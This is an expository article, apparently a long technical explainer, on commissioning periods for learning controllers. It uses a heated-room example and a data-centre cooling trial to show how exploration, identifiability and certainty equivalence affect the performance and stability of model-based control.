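# Commissioning periods in learned-dynamics control: exploring before deployment, and what it buys and costs in safety

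## What a commissioning period is

A controller is a device or program that sets the inputs of a physical system to bring it to a desired condition and keep it there. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room and turns the heating up or down. Some controllers also use a model of the system, which predicts the effect of an input before the controller applies it. Many buildings and machines have no such model, so the operator can let the controller build one during a commissioning period, a limited time at the start when it varies the inputs to find out how the system responds. Afterwards, the controller uses the fitted model to pursue its goal. *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, Abate and Cullen, 2022) uses the term in this sense for PEARL, a controller that learns to run simulated buildings without prior data on them. In an earlier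 trial in a data centre, the period lasted only three hours.

The usual alternative in a heated building is a heating curve, which sets the heat supply from the current outdoor temperature alone. A controller with a model can account for tomorrow's weather and when people will be in the building. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) cites a field study of a residential building in which predictive control used 26% to 49% less energy for heating and cooling than a simple on-off controller. Savings of that size explain why a designer would be willing to disturb a working building to get a model.

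### One heated room

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Take as the plant a single room with a radiator. Its state is whatever one has to know about it now in order to predict what comes next. Here one number will do, the temperature error x, which is the measured temperature minus the target. The action, or input, u is the heat the radiator delivers above or below the steady amount that balances the room's usual losses, so u can be negative. Suppose the room obeys

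x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + 1·u(t) + w(t)

If the room is left alone, its temperature error shrinks by a tenth at each step. One extra unit of heat raises the next temperature by one degree. The last term, w, is noise from disturbances such as an open door, a burst of sunshine or a crowd of visitors. Its variance is 1 in the worked figures below.

The controller starts with only the general form, a·x + b·u + noise, and must estimate the coefficients a and b from data. A pair of estimates is a dynamics model, since it predicts the next state from the present state and the action.

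A cost measures how bad each step was. Here it is x² + u², which penalises both discomfort and heating effort. A constraint is a limit that holds regardless of the cost, such as a minimum temperature or a valve's maximum opening. Feedback means computing the action from the measured state, as in the rule u = K·x, where the gain K is a fixed number. A feedback rule that keeps the state from growing without bound is a stabilising controller. For this room, even K = 0 gives a stabilising controller.

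The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the field's standard test problem. It has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and no constraints. When a and b are known, the best rule is a constant gain K = −abP/(1 + b²P), where P is the positive solution of P = 1 + a²P/(1 + b²P). For the room, P is 1.48 and K is −0.54. If the room is one degree too cold, the rule adds 0.54 units of heat, and on average the room is still 0.36 degrees too cold at the next step. The long-run average cost under this rule is 1.48 per step, compared with 5.26 if the radiator stays at its steady setting.

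Real plants don't fully meet these assumptions, and they have constraints. Model-predictive control (MPC) can handle both. At each step, it uses the model to plan several actions ahead, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again. This replanning is a form of feedback, so it compensates for some of the model's errors.

Both LQR and MPC need a model, but the controller has only estimates. Certainty equivalence means using those estimates in the design formula as if they were true. It is the simplest way to use a fitted model, and most of the schemes discussed here take this approach.

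Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, the total extra cost compared with a controller that had the right model from the start. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, write it as the sum over all steps of the cost incurred minus the best achievable average cost. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in that sum, including exploration. Suppose the room's controller explores by choosing heat at random with a variance of 1. Its cost then settles at about 11.5 per step, so every further step of exploration adds roughly ten units of regret. That cost is higher than with no feedback control at all, and the controller has to make up for it later.

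### The two-phase scheme

With these terms the scheme fits in four lines:

1. Explore. For N steps, choose inputs that vary enough to be informative, apply them, and record each state, input and next state.
2. Fit. Find the values of a and b that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors, (x(t+1) − a·x(t) − b·u(t))², over the record.
3. Switch. Compute a controller from the fitted values.
4. Control. Run that controller for the remaining T − N steps.

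The variation in step 1 is called excitation. Without it, the radiator stays at its steady setting, u is zero in every row of the record, and any value of b fits equally well.

*Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) follows these steps on a simulated commercial building with one heated zone. A randomised controller switched the radiator valve between its extremes for one week. A linear model fitted to that week's data then predicted the building's behaviour well enough for MPC, on both the training data and separate test data.

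Researchers who study bandits, which are simplified problems of repeated choice under uncertainty, call the same plan explore-then-commit. *Regret Minimization in Partially Observable Linear Quadratic Control* (2020) analyses a version for linear plants whose state the controller cannot see directly. The controller explores by applying random inputs, and its regret during this phase grows in proportion to the phase's length, as in the room example.

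### Experimenting and updating

After the switch ends the exploration phase, the controller may still experiment, by adding variation to its inputs to gain information. It may also still update, by refitting its model to the data from normal operation. Writers often conflate the two.

Plain explore-then-commit neither experiments nor updates its model after commissioning. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues updates without experimenting. During a short warm-up, it uses a stabilising gain supplied by the designer and adds random noise. It then drops the noise permanently, but at regular intervals it refits the model to all the data recorded so far and recomputes the gain. PEARL also updates without experimenting, refitting at the end of each day after commissioning. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) analyses a controller that does both. It keeps adding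 random noise to its inputs indefinitely, but the variance shrinks as one over the square root of elapsed time, so at step 10,000 it is a hundredth of its starting value. The remaining option, experimenting without updating, is useless to the controller itself, though an operator might order it to gather data for a later refit.

*Model Predictive Control with Active Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Heirung, Paulson and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the difference can matter by testing four versions of MPC on a simulated chemical reactor. The controller had to hold a concentration at 0.5 mol/dm³ and never let it fall below 0.485. Five minutes into the run, the reaction constant dropped by 10%.

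- With a frozen model, the concentration fell well below the limit.
- A second version stopped controlling for a minute and a half to run a fresh identification experiment. It recovered the constant to within 2.4%, but the reactor had drifted in the meantime, and small breaches of the limit kept recurring.
- A third updated its model continuously from normal running. Its estimate converged slowly, and it broke the limit as well.
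- The last also nudged the flow rate in small steps whenever its prediction error passed a threshold, and this reduced the loss of performance.

The plant changed mid-run, which is the least favourable situation for a frozen model, so the ranking may not hold in a room that does not change. The case still shows that updating a model does not replace experimenting, because the third controller had plenty of data but too little of it was informative.

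Researchers use the term "passive learning" in different ways. Heirung and colleagues use it to mean updating without experiments. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026), a work on building models, uses it to mean drawing the inputs at random, which is a kind of experiment.

### What the scheme is not

The more common way to prepare a learning controller is to train it in a simulator and install it afterwards. This requires no experiments on the real plant, but somebody has to write the simulator. Jeen and colleagues estimate that an accurate one for a single building can take an expert months to write, and say that writing one is impossible without the building's layout and thermal properties. Training can also be long. They mention a controller for a five-zone building that trained for eight simulated years before it was ready.

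A designer can also fit the model to historical logs from the existing controller without disturbing the occupants. However, nobody chose the inputs in those logs for what they would reveal, which is the sole basis for choosing inputs in a commissioning period.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, uses "offline learning" for methods that keep data collection and learning separate from the controller's operation, and "online learning" for those that adapt the model during operation. A two-phase scheme with a frozen model is offline in this sense, but unusual in that its data come from the plant it will run. The most extreme online controllers never stop experimenting, and the theory of these is much older than the phrase "commissioning period".

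### Dual control

Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) introduced the idea that one input can both direct the plant toward its goal and reveal information about the plant through its response. These aims conflict because good estimation requires larger corrections than steady control does.

Simple rules handle the conflict badly. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) shows this on a plant of the same form as the room. Suppose the controller knows the coefficient 0.9 but is unsure of the heater's strength b, with a best estimate of 1 and a variance of 8, and the room is two degrees too cold. If the controller minimises only the next step's cost, certainty equivalence gives 0.9 units of heat, while a cautious rule, which uses less heat when b is more uncertain, gives 0.18. The room's response to 0.18 units reduces the variance only from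 8 to 6.4, whereas the response to 0.9 units would reduce it to 1.1. With still greater uncertainty, the cautious rule hardly heats at all and so hardly learns, a failure that control theorists call turn-off.

Certainty equivalence can fail in the same way. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a two-step problem on a similar plant in which the best initial estimate of b was zero. A certainty-equivalent controller treats that estimate as exact, so it applies no heat and gets no data that could correct the estimate. Its average cost was 24.1. The best possible first input, which is worth applying only as an experiment, lowered the cost to 17.6. This was the most extreme of their seven cases. In most of the others, the gaps were far smaller, and the more sophisticated rules did not reliably beat the simple ones.

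In principle, there is an exact answer. Feldbaum (1960) derived the optimal algorithm in general form in *Dual control theory. II*. The state is enlarged to include the controller's uncertainty as well as the temperature. The algorithm then works backwards from the final step, choosing at each point the action with the lowest expected total cost from there on. The Bellman equation expresses this recursion. The resulting controller experiments exactly when doing so lowers the expected total cost, without needing a separate rule for when to explore.

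The calculation is impractically large. For the room, the enlarged state consists of six numbers: the temperature error, two estimates, their two variances and the covariance between them. A grid with a hundred values for each has a trillion points. Algebra does not avoid the problem, because even in Klenske and Hennig's example, with a horizon of only two steps and a single unknown coefficient, the expected cost has no closed form. Coarser grids give poor answers. In a three-dimensional test problem in *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020), dynamic programming on a grid reached a cost of 43.0, while an approximate method reached 35.3.

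Theorists have exact results for some special cases and are still adding to them. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) solves a worst-case version of the problem for plants with a single input and known internal dynamics. In the room example, this means knowing the 0.9 but not the heater's strength. The optimal policy adds a random component to its inputs while data are scarce, then switches to certainty equivalence once there are enough. This is close to a commissioning period followed by a switch, except that the period ends when there are enough data rather than at a fixed time. The result offers some reassurance to anyone who adopts the two-phase scheme for its simplicity, although it applies only to this special case.

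For most plants, then, the designer has to use judgement, rather than the Bellman equation, to decide which inputs the controller should try, when it should stop exploring, and how to keep it within its constraints meanwhile. The controller can choose inputs at random, the baseline in *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design*, or steer toward conditions where its predictions are least certain, as PEARL does. Exploration lasted a week in the simulated commercial building and three hours in the data centre, but neither figure comes from a theory of how much data is enough. The constraints apply from the first step, when the controller's model is least able to predict which inputs would break them.

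## What deliberate experiments reveal that normal operation hides

Most buildings that might get a learning controller already have an ordinary one, often with years of records. Whether those records could replace a commissioning period depends on how the old controller chose its inputs. If it used a simple feedback rule, the records can be nearly useless.

### One record, many models

Suppose the heated room has run for a year under the rule u = −0.5·x, so that the radiator gives half a unit of extra heat for every degree the room is too cold. With this rule in place, the room obeys

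x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) − 0.5·x(t) + w(t) = 0.4·x(t) + w(t)

An engineer with a year of data can estimate the 0.4 very accurately, but every pair of coefficients with a − 0.5·b = 0.4 produces the same number. The true pair is (0.9, 1), but (0.5, 0.2) also fits. That second pair describes a room that settles faster by itself and has a radiator only a fifth as strong. Both models make identical predictions for every step of the record, so ten more years of such data would not distinguish them.

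The choice starts to matter when the engineer changes the rule. Suppose the new controller is meant to cancel the temperature error in a single step, which takes a gain of −a/b. The weak-radiator model gives a gain of −2.5, so the closed-loop coefficient in the real room becomes 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6. If the room starts one degree too cold, it is 1.6 degrees too warm after one step, 2.6 too cold after two, and more than ten degrees off after five. The new controller has destabilized a room that was stable without feedback.

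A penalty on heating effort makes the mistake milder. Under the cost x² + u², the weak-radiator model leads to a gain of only −0.12, because heating has too little effect in that model to justify much effort. The room stays stable, but its long-run cost is 2.55 per step, compared with 1.49 under the old rule. The engineer has used a model that fitted the data perfectly to replace a nearly optimal controller with a much worse one.

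Control theorists have long known about this problem. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, worked through a plant of the same form under a proportional rule and pointed out that even knowing the controller's gain does not help separate a from b. Knowing one coefficient beforehand does help, because if a is 0.9, then b must be 1. Changing the gain partway through, which is already a small experiment, also helps. If the room spends some time under u = −0.2·x, its closed-loop coefficient there is 0.7, and the equations a − 0.5·b = 0.4 and a − 0.2·b = 0.7 have only one solution, the true one.

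Cruder methods of analysis can give a wrong answer instead of an inconclusive one. In the room's record, each degree of cold always coincides with an extra half unit of heat. If the engineer correlates the two without requiring that the heat come before its effect, each unit of heat appears to make the room two degrees colder. The analysis has recovered the inverse of the controller's rule. Gustavsson and colleagues warn of this failure in correlation and spectral methods.

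An engineer cannot always discover the ambiguity afterwards, either. Gustavsson and colleagues show that when the plant's order (roughly, how many past steps its present depends on) is unknown, the true plant and a family of more complicated ones can fit data taken under a fixed linear controller equally well. The engineer therefore has to take the precaution before collecting the data. The ambiguity can also affect only some of the parameters. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example with three unknown parameters in which closed-loop data determine one but cannot separate the other two.

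### Persistent excitation

The formal version of excitation is persistent excitation, which comes in degrees. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it using a Hankel matrix. The first row of this matrix is the input sequence, and each later row is the same sequence shifted by one more step, for k rows in total. The input is persistently exciting of order k if the matrix has full row rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others.

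A radiator held at a constant non-zero setting reaches only order 1, because each row is a copy of the one above. A sine wave reaches order 2, because each value is a fixed combination of the previous two. Independent random settings reach any order the length of the record allows.

The order the engineer needs depends on the plant. Willems' fundamental lemma shows that, for a linear plant without noise, the engineer can use one sufficiently exciting record to check whether any other trajectory of length L could have come from the same plant. The record must contain at least (m + 1)(n + L) − 1 steps, where m is the number of inputs and n the number of states. For single transitions in the room, m and n are 1 and L is 2, so five steps are enough. Real commissioning periods last much longer, mainly because the plants are noisy.

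Noise also makes the definition misleading under feedback. In the year-long record, disturbances keep changing the temperature and the radiator keeps responding, so the heat settings look random and pass the test at any order. The record is still ambiguous, because the heat is always exactly −0.5 times the temperature error. An engineer therefore has to look at the state and the input together.

Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues (2009), in *Identification and the information matrix*, call data informative for a set of models if no two different models in the set predict it equally well. The tool for checking this is the information matrix, whose inverse gives the variances of the estimated coefficients. For the room, whose noise has variance 1, the matrix for a single step contains the average values of x², u² and x·u, and its determinant is

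E[x²]·E[u²] − E[x·u]²

Under u = −0.5·x the determinant is zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the variance of the estimate of b is infinite. If the controller adds random heat with variance s to the amount its rule gives, the determinant becomes s·E[x²], and after N steps the variance of the estimate of b is about 1/(N·s). Estimating b with a standard error of 0.1 then takes a hundred steps with s = 1 and ten thousand with s = 0.01.

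Disturbances during normal operation can sometimes make a deliberate experiment unnecessary. If the old rule also used the previous temperature, the heat would no longer be a fixed multiple of the current error, and the experimenter could distinguish a from b using ordinary records. An integral term, which makes the controller respond to the accumulated error, has the same effect in this room. Gevers and colleagues found that, in general, a more complex controller reduces the outside excitation the experimenter must add, and that this trade-off is exact.

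Ordinary operation can sometimes supply a good enough model, which weakens the case for experiments, though less than it may seem. In *Least costly identification experiment for control*, Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006) simulated a fourth-order plant whose existing controller was complex enough for the plant to be identified from ordinary operation. They calculated that this would take 4,901 samples to produce a model good enough for redesigning the controller. That figure relied on an initial estimate of the plant, but across 46 other plants consistent with the same initial data, the longest wait was 5,897 samples. They also assumed that the engineer knows the plant's order exactly, which they describe as the only really restrictive assumption behind their condition for identifying a plant this way.

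### When the hidden part does no harm

A controller can work with an incorrect model if the model gives the right gain, and different models can give the same gain. Suppose heating is free, so the best rule cancels the error completely, and the room is already running under that rule, u = −0.9·x. The closed-loop coefficient is then zero, and the models that fit the record are those with a = 0.9·b. The radiator's strength can't be determined from such data, but every one of these models gives the gain −0.9. Vignola and colleagues use this case to distinguish invisible errors in a model from harmful ones. Under the rule u = −0.5·x, by contrast, the ratio a/b varied from model to model, and so did the gain.

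*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) makes the distinction precise. Controller identifiability holds if every change to the plant that is undetectable under the optimal feedback also leaves the optimal gain unchanged. Liu assumes that the designer has a nominal model and knows the true plant lies within some distance of it, which shrinks as the horizon T grows. If the condition holds, the best possible controller's worst-case regret grows no faster than log T. If it fails, even the best controller's worst-case regret grows like the square root of T. At T = 10,000, log T is about 9 and the square root of T is 100, before multiplying by constants that depend on the plant.

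The harmless case is rare. Liu proves that when the control objective penalizes inputs and the state matrix is invertible (for the room, this only means that 0.9 is not zero), controller identifiability requires the data to determine the entire plant, apart from any redundant parameters. Heating costs money, so the room's objective penalizes it, and a room with both coefficients unknown fails this condition. If the engineer knows the radiator's strength from its data sheet, the condition holds, and the optimal controller's records contain enough information to keep improving it. Such prior knowledge may solve the problem with less effort than an experiment.

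### Three hours on a server floor

The theory shows that operating data can be useless, but most real records fall between useless and sufficient. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) directly compares experiments with ordinary records on a working floor of a large Google data centre.

Server racks stand in rows between alternating hot and cold aisles. Dozens of air handling units take in the hot air, cool it with chilled water and blow it into the cold aisles. Each unit has two inputs, its fan speed and the opening of its water valve. The controller has to keep the cold-aisle temperature and the air-pressure difference between aisles close to, but not above, their upper limits, using as little fan power and water as possible. Previously, each unit had its own hand-tuned PID controller, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total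 and its rate of change.

The new controller used MPC with a linear model and 30-second time steps. The model predicted each sensor's next reading from the last five steps of readings and settings, the current server load, and the current water temperature. A fully general linear model of so many sensors and units would have had an enormous number of coefficients, so the team used the layout of the floor to remove most of them. For example, a pressure reading could depend on at most the ten nearest units, and units in equivalent positions shared coefficients. Before it had any data, the model predicted that nothing would change.

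To explore, the controller sent every fan and valve on its own random walk:

next setting = present setting + v, where v is uniform between −Δ and Δ

If the result fell outside a range set for safety, the controller moved it to the nearest end of the range. The limit Δ on each change protected the hardware, which large jumps can wear out. Three hours of this gave 360 steps of data.

The team then fitted the same kind of model to three different records and ran a controller with each for about a day:

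- three hours of random-walk exploration;
- one week of logs from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data;
- three hours under a certainty-equivalent controller that used all the data so far at each step.

All three controllers kept temperatures and pressures near their targets most of the time, though the log-trained one was furthest off. Lazic and colleagues measured running cost as a weighted combination of fan power and water use. To compare costs fairly, they kept only the readings where temperature was within 0.25 °C of its target and pressure was similarly close. They then split the results by incoming water temperature and by server load as a fraction of the maximum.

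| Incoming water | Server load | Exploration, 3 hours | PID logs, 1 week | Certainty equivalence, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20.5 °C | up to 0.7 | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| above 20.5 °C | up to 0.7 | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| up to 20.5 °C | above 0.7 | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| above 20.5 °C | above 0.7 | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| any | any | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

The model from deliberate exploration gave the cheapest control in every row. Lazic and colleagues' explanation for the weakness of the logs is much like the one for the room's logs. The PID controllers kept the temperature of the air leaving each unit a fixed amount above that of the incoming water. A model fitted to their logs may learn that fixed difference instead of the effect of the fans and valves. When readings barely change, a model can also predict well by forecasting no change.

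The certainty-equivalent controller did worst. It used a wider range of settings than the PID controllers had, but like the controller in Bar-Shalom and Tse's simulation, it chose none of them in order to learn.

The cost gap between exploration and certainty equivalence looks solid. Incoming water was warmer during the certainty-equivalent test, which raises the cost of cooling, but weather and load account for little of the difference. When all three controllers are weighted by the conditions the exploration model met, the average costs are 110 for exploration, 118 for the logs and 137 for certainty equivalence. The gap between exploration and the logs is less certain. Before any readings were excluded, their average costs were nearly the same, at 115.9 and 116.6. The advantage of about 7% appears only after Lazic and colleagues restrict the comparison to on-target readings, which removes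 14% of the exploration controller's data and 23% of the log-trained controller's. They have a good reason to do this, since a controller can save money by missing its targets, and they say the raw averages are not directly comparable. Still, the benefit over the logs was partly better tracking and only partly lower cost.

In a separate test, the exploration model took over the PID controllers' task of holding the air leaving each unit at its offset. The team ran it for a day and compared it with a week of PID control. The average cost was 116.7 with the model and 142.2 with PID control. PID control had the lower cost with cool water and a light load, at 95.3 against 106.4, but the higher cost with warm water and a heavy load, at 187.8 against 128.7. One reason may be that PID controllers work independently, so some units can run at full capacity while their neighbours do little, whereas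 MPC sets all the units together.

These figures are in units of the controller's quadratic cost, which exaggerates the difference in money. In dollars, the new controller cost 94% as much as the PID controllers on the same task. When it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly, it cost 90.7% as much, which is the source of the estimated saving of about 9% on cooling the server floor. Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure would need longer experiments.

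The trial has other limits. Each model came from a single record and ran for about one day, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if the team repeated the trial. Conditions also depended on the weather and the servers, and a reviewer asked, in the reviews published by NIPS (2018), how hard it would be to keep the water temperature the same in every test. The controller started with an empty model but had some prior knowledge, because its safe ranges for fans and valves came from historical data, the same kind of data that had proved inferior for fitting the model. Engineers can evidently learn from logs which settings are safe, even if they can't learn what the settings do. Where there are no logs, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually, which would presumably take longer than three hours.

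The trial's main practical result may be how little time it took. Existing methods typically take weeks to set up the cooling on a new floor, but a few hours of random settings in the trial produced a controller that was at least competitive.

### Aiming the experiment

The random walk on the server floor treated every fan and valve alike. An engineer who knows what the model is for can often learn more from the same amount of disturbance, because some model errors matter far more than others.

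In the heated room, with the cost x² + u², an error of 0.1 in a shifts the computed gain by about 0.08, while the same error in b shifts it by only 0.02. The extra running cost grows with the square of the error in the gain, so an error in a adds roughly fifteen times as much running cost as an equal error in b. A good experiment for this controller would therefore concentrate on estimating a.

How the experimenter disturbs the plant also matters. One experiment switches feedback off and applies random heat with variance 1. Another keeps the rule u = −0.5·x and adds the same random heat to it. Feedback holds the temperature closer to its target, so each step reveals less about the gain, and the experiment needs 295 steps to match 100 without feedback. But its cost is only 2.5 units per step above the optimum, compared with 10 without feedback, so the total excess cost is about 730 units instead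 of 1,000. Gustavsson and colleagues pointed out in 1976 that, in general, feedback need not reduce accuracy and the best possible experiment may require it.

Bombois and colleagues built a design method, least-costly identification, around this kind of calculation. The engineer first decides how well the new controller must perform, then finds the experiment that guarantees this performance with the smallest disturbance to production, the shortest duration or some compromise between the two. The older approach was to fix the power of the input and look for the most accurate model that power allowed.

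The guarantee works by comparing two sets of models. One contains the models that remain plausible after the experiment, at a chosen level of confidence. The other contains the models for which the new controller would perform well enough. The experiment has done its job once every plausible model is also an acceptable one. Ebadat, Wahlberg and colleagues (2014), in *Applications Oriented Input Design in Time-Domain Through Cyclic Methods*, write the condition approximately as

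I ≥ (γ·χ²/2)·V″

Here I is the information matrix. V is the performance lost when the controller uses a wrong model, and V″ is its curvature, which is large in the directions where model errors reduce performance most. The largest acceptable loss is 1/γ, and χ² is a constant that rises with the required confidence. The inequality has to hold in every direction, so in the room example the experiment must supply a lot of information about a but less about b. It need not supply any information about combinations of coefficients that have no effect on performance.

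In their simulated example, Bombois and colleagues compared optimally designed signals with white noise in experiments of 500 to 4,500 samples. The designed signals met the same performance guarantee at between a third and a half of the cost at every length tested.

Least-costly designs limit how much the experiment disturbs the plant on average, but a real plant usually has limits on individual values too. A valve cannot open beyond 100%, and a server aisle has a maximum temperature. Without any limits, the best experiment is the most violent one. *Optimizing the Driving Profile for Vehicle Mass Estimation* (2025), which plans how to drive a vehicle in order to estimate its mass, notes that an unconstrained design may call for very large accelerations and speeds. Engineers usually design the signal's power spectrum, meaning how its power is spread over frequencies, because that makes the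 optimisation tractable. It is easy to include a limit on average power in this kind of design, but not a limit on each individual value.

Ebadat and colleagues therefore choose the input values directly. Like MPC, their method replans a sequence of inputs at every step, within the limits on both inputs and outputs. It stops when the information matrix satisfies the inequality. The resulting optimisation problem is harder, and they solve it by alternating between two simpler ones. The method still relies on a model to predict whether an input will push the output past its limit.

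The best experiment depends on the plant's coefficients, which are what the engineer runs the experiment to find. Bombois and colleagues start with a rough estimate from a short, cheap earlier experiment, and they can check the design against many plants consistent with that estimate. Another solution is to redesign the experiment while it runs.

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) proved in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* that this second solution works. Their learner explores for T steps, with a cap on the average squared size of its inputs, and then proposes a controller. Its loss is how much worse that controller performs than the best one. The algorithm estimates the plant, computes the inputs that would be most useful for the task if the estimate were right, applies them, and repeats with the improved estimate. Its final loss is within a constant factor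 of the lowest that any exploration strategy could achieve on that plant. They also construct plants on which exploration that ignores the task and tries to learn everything equally well does worse by an arbitrarily large factor. A similar criticism applies to rules like PEARL's, which seek out the conditions where predictions are least certain, whether or not the controller needs to know about them.

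They also prove two other results that are relevant to the server floor. Certainty equivalence is an optimal way to turn the collected data into a controller, but strategies that keep regret low while learning, the usual aim in online control, are markedly suboptimal for gathering that data. Lazic and colleagues saw something similar when they let a certainty-equivalent controller collect its own data, so certainty equivalence seems to be a good policy only after the switch.

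The theorem covers linear plants, and its loss depends only on the final controller, so poor control during the T steps of exploration does not increase it. The cap on average input power gives little protection, because a learner can stay within it and still apply an occasional input large enough to push a temperature past its limit.

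## How a partly fitted model misleads the controller

Even a well-designed experiment runs for a limited number of steps, so the fitted coefficients always contain some error. This error does no harm until the controller starts to act on the model. The effect depends on the error's size and direction, and on how strongly the controller responds to its measurements.

### From a wrong estimate to an unstable room

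Suppose the engineer already knows the room's coefficient of 0.9 and needs only the radiator's strength b, whose true value is 1. During commissioning, the controller sets the heat at random to half a unit above or below its steady amount. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, as before. After N steps, the least-squares estimate of b, written b̂, has a standard error of

1/(0.5·√N) = 2/√N

To halve the error, the controller has to explore for four times as long.

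Suppose also that heating is free. After the switch, a certainty-equivalent controller tries to cancel the whole temperature error in one step, using the gain −0.9/b̂. The real radiator has a strength of 1, so the room obeys

x(t+1) = 0.9·(1 − 1/b̂)·x(t) + w(t)

The temperature error stays bounded only if the coefficient in front of x(t) lies between −1 and 1. A perfect estimate makes the coefficient zero. If b̂ is positive but below 0.474, the coefficient falls below −1, and every correction overshoots the target by more than the error it corrects. The table gives the result for several estimates, measuring performance by the long-run average of x².

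| Estimate of b | Gain | Coefficient in the real room | Long-run cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −2.25 | −1.35 | grows without bound |
| 0.5 | −1.80 | −0.90 | 5.26 |
| 0.6 | −1.50 | −0.60 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | −1.13 | −0.23 | 1.05 |
| 1.0 | −0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | −0.75 | 0.15 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | −0.60 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2.0 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.25 |

An estimate 0.5 too high raises the cost by 10%, while one 0.5 too low raises it more than fivefold, to the level of a room with no feedback. Overestimating the radiator's effect makes the controller add too little heat, so the room takes longer to recover. But however high the estimate, the coefficient never exceeds 0.9, its value in a room left alone.

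If the noise is normally distributed, commissioning for 25 steps produces an unstable controller about 9% of the time, because the standard error is 0.4 and the threshold of 0.474 lies about 1.3 standard errors below the true value. The probability falls to 0.4% after 100 steps and to one in a million after about 330.

The danger here comes from aggressive control. Under the cost x² + u², which penalizes heating, any positive estimate of b gives a gain of at most 0.63 in magnitude, and the real room is stable with any such gain. Instability would require a negative estimate, which has a probability of about 0.6% after 25 steps, and an engineer would reject it anyway because radiators heat rooms.

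However, weak control can be unsafe. If the temperature error grew by 10% per step without control, a large enough overestimate of b would make the controller's corrections too weak to stop the growth.

### Trusting the estimate or allowing for its error

A controller that uses only b̂ ignores the estimate's uncertainty, which can be calculated from the same data. Suppose 25 steps give an estimate of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 1.23. The certainty-equivalent gain is −2, which keeps the room stable only if the true b lies between −0.05 and 0.95. The confidence interval extends past both ends of that range.

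A robust controller has to be stable for every value in the interval, which limits its gain to about 0.3 units of heat per degree. In the real room, that gives a cost of 1.56, while the certainty-equivalent gain makes the temperature error grow by 10% per step. But after 25 steps, requiring stability across the whole interval would reject the certainty-equivalent gain in about 23% of commissioning periods, although the gain would be unstable in only 9%.

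Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, developed a general version for linear plants with many states and inputs. Their method fits the model by least squares, then estimates the size of its errors by refitting it to many simulated records. The last step chooses the controller that minimises

(cost predicted by the fitted model) / (1 − H)

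where H bounds how strongly the feedback loop could amplify the model's errors. H has to be below 1, and any controller that meets this condition stabilises the real plant, as long as the error estimates are large enough. If no controller meets it, the method reports that the problem has no solution.

They prove that the relative extra cost of this controller is at most

5·(ε_A + ε_B·‖K\*‖)·R

Here ε_A and ε_B bound the errors in the matrices that correspond to the room's a and b, K\* is the best gain, and R is the largest factor by which the best loop amplifies a disturbance. The result holds if the expression without the 5 is at most one fifth. The bound on the gap is proportional to the model error.

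*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* proves that ignoring model error leads to a gap proportional to the square of that error. Model error shrinks as 1/√N, so the guaranteed gap shrinks as 1/N with certainty equivalence and as 1/√N with the robust design. Cutting the guaranteed gap tenfold therefore takes ten times as much data with certainty equivalence and a hundred times as much with the robust design. But the faster rate holds only if the model error is below a threshold, which is much stricter than the robust design's. A threshold is necessary because the squared relationship fails for large errors. In the room example, the extra cost grows roughly as the square of the error in b̂ when that error is small, but becomes infinite as b̂ falls to 0.474.

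Neither theorem gives a practical number of steps. For the room with the cost x² + u², the robust guarantee applies once the error in b is at most 0.24, which takes about 270 steps at 95% confidence. The certainty-equivalence guarantee requires an error of about 0.001, or nearly 13 million steps, even though the controller is stable for every positive estimate. Its proof uses a single crude bound for several quantities to keep the algebra simple. The certainty-equivalence theorem is still useful for its scaling and for showing that certainty equivalence tolerates large errors less well than robust control.

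Dean and colleagues' simulation supports that finding. Their plant has three weakly linked states, each of which grows by about 1% per step if left alone. The objective penalises effort a thousand times as heavily as error, so the best controller does little more than hold the plant steady, and small mistakes can leave it unstable. They repeated the commissioning 100 times. After 60 six-step experiments, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the plant in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. When it did, it often outperformed the robust controllers. When it fails, the user gets no warning, whereas with the robust method the user is told that the uncertainty is too large.

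Much of the performance lost to robust design came from guarding against poor performance rather than instability. When Dean and colleagues kept the stability condition but minimised the ordinary predicted cost, the controllers performed nearly ten times better than those from the full worst-case design. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient* explains why. Once the model is accurate enough, the stability condition no longer restricts the choice of controller, and the method returns the certainty-equivalent one.

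An engineer who has to switch early is therefore better off keeping that condition, and loses little by keeping it after a long commissioning period. If the method finds no solution, the model isn't ready for the switch, and whether to explore further depends on the cost.

### Planners that find the model's mistakes

The room's model has only two coefficients that can be wrong. A neural network has thousands, and may predict well near its training data but badly elsewhere. A planner can make this problem worse because it searches for the plan with the best predicted result, and may choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

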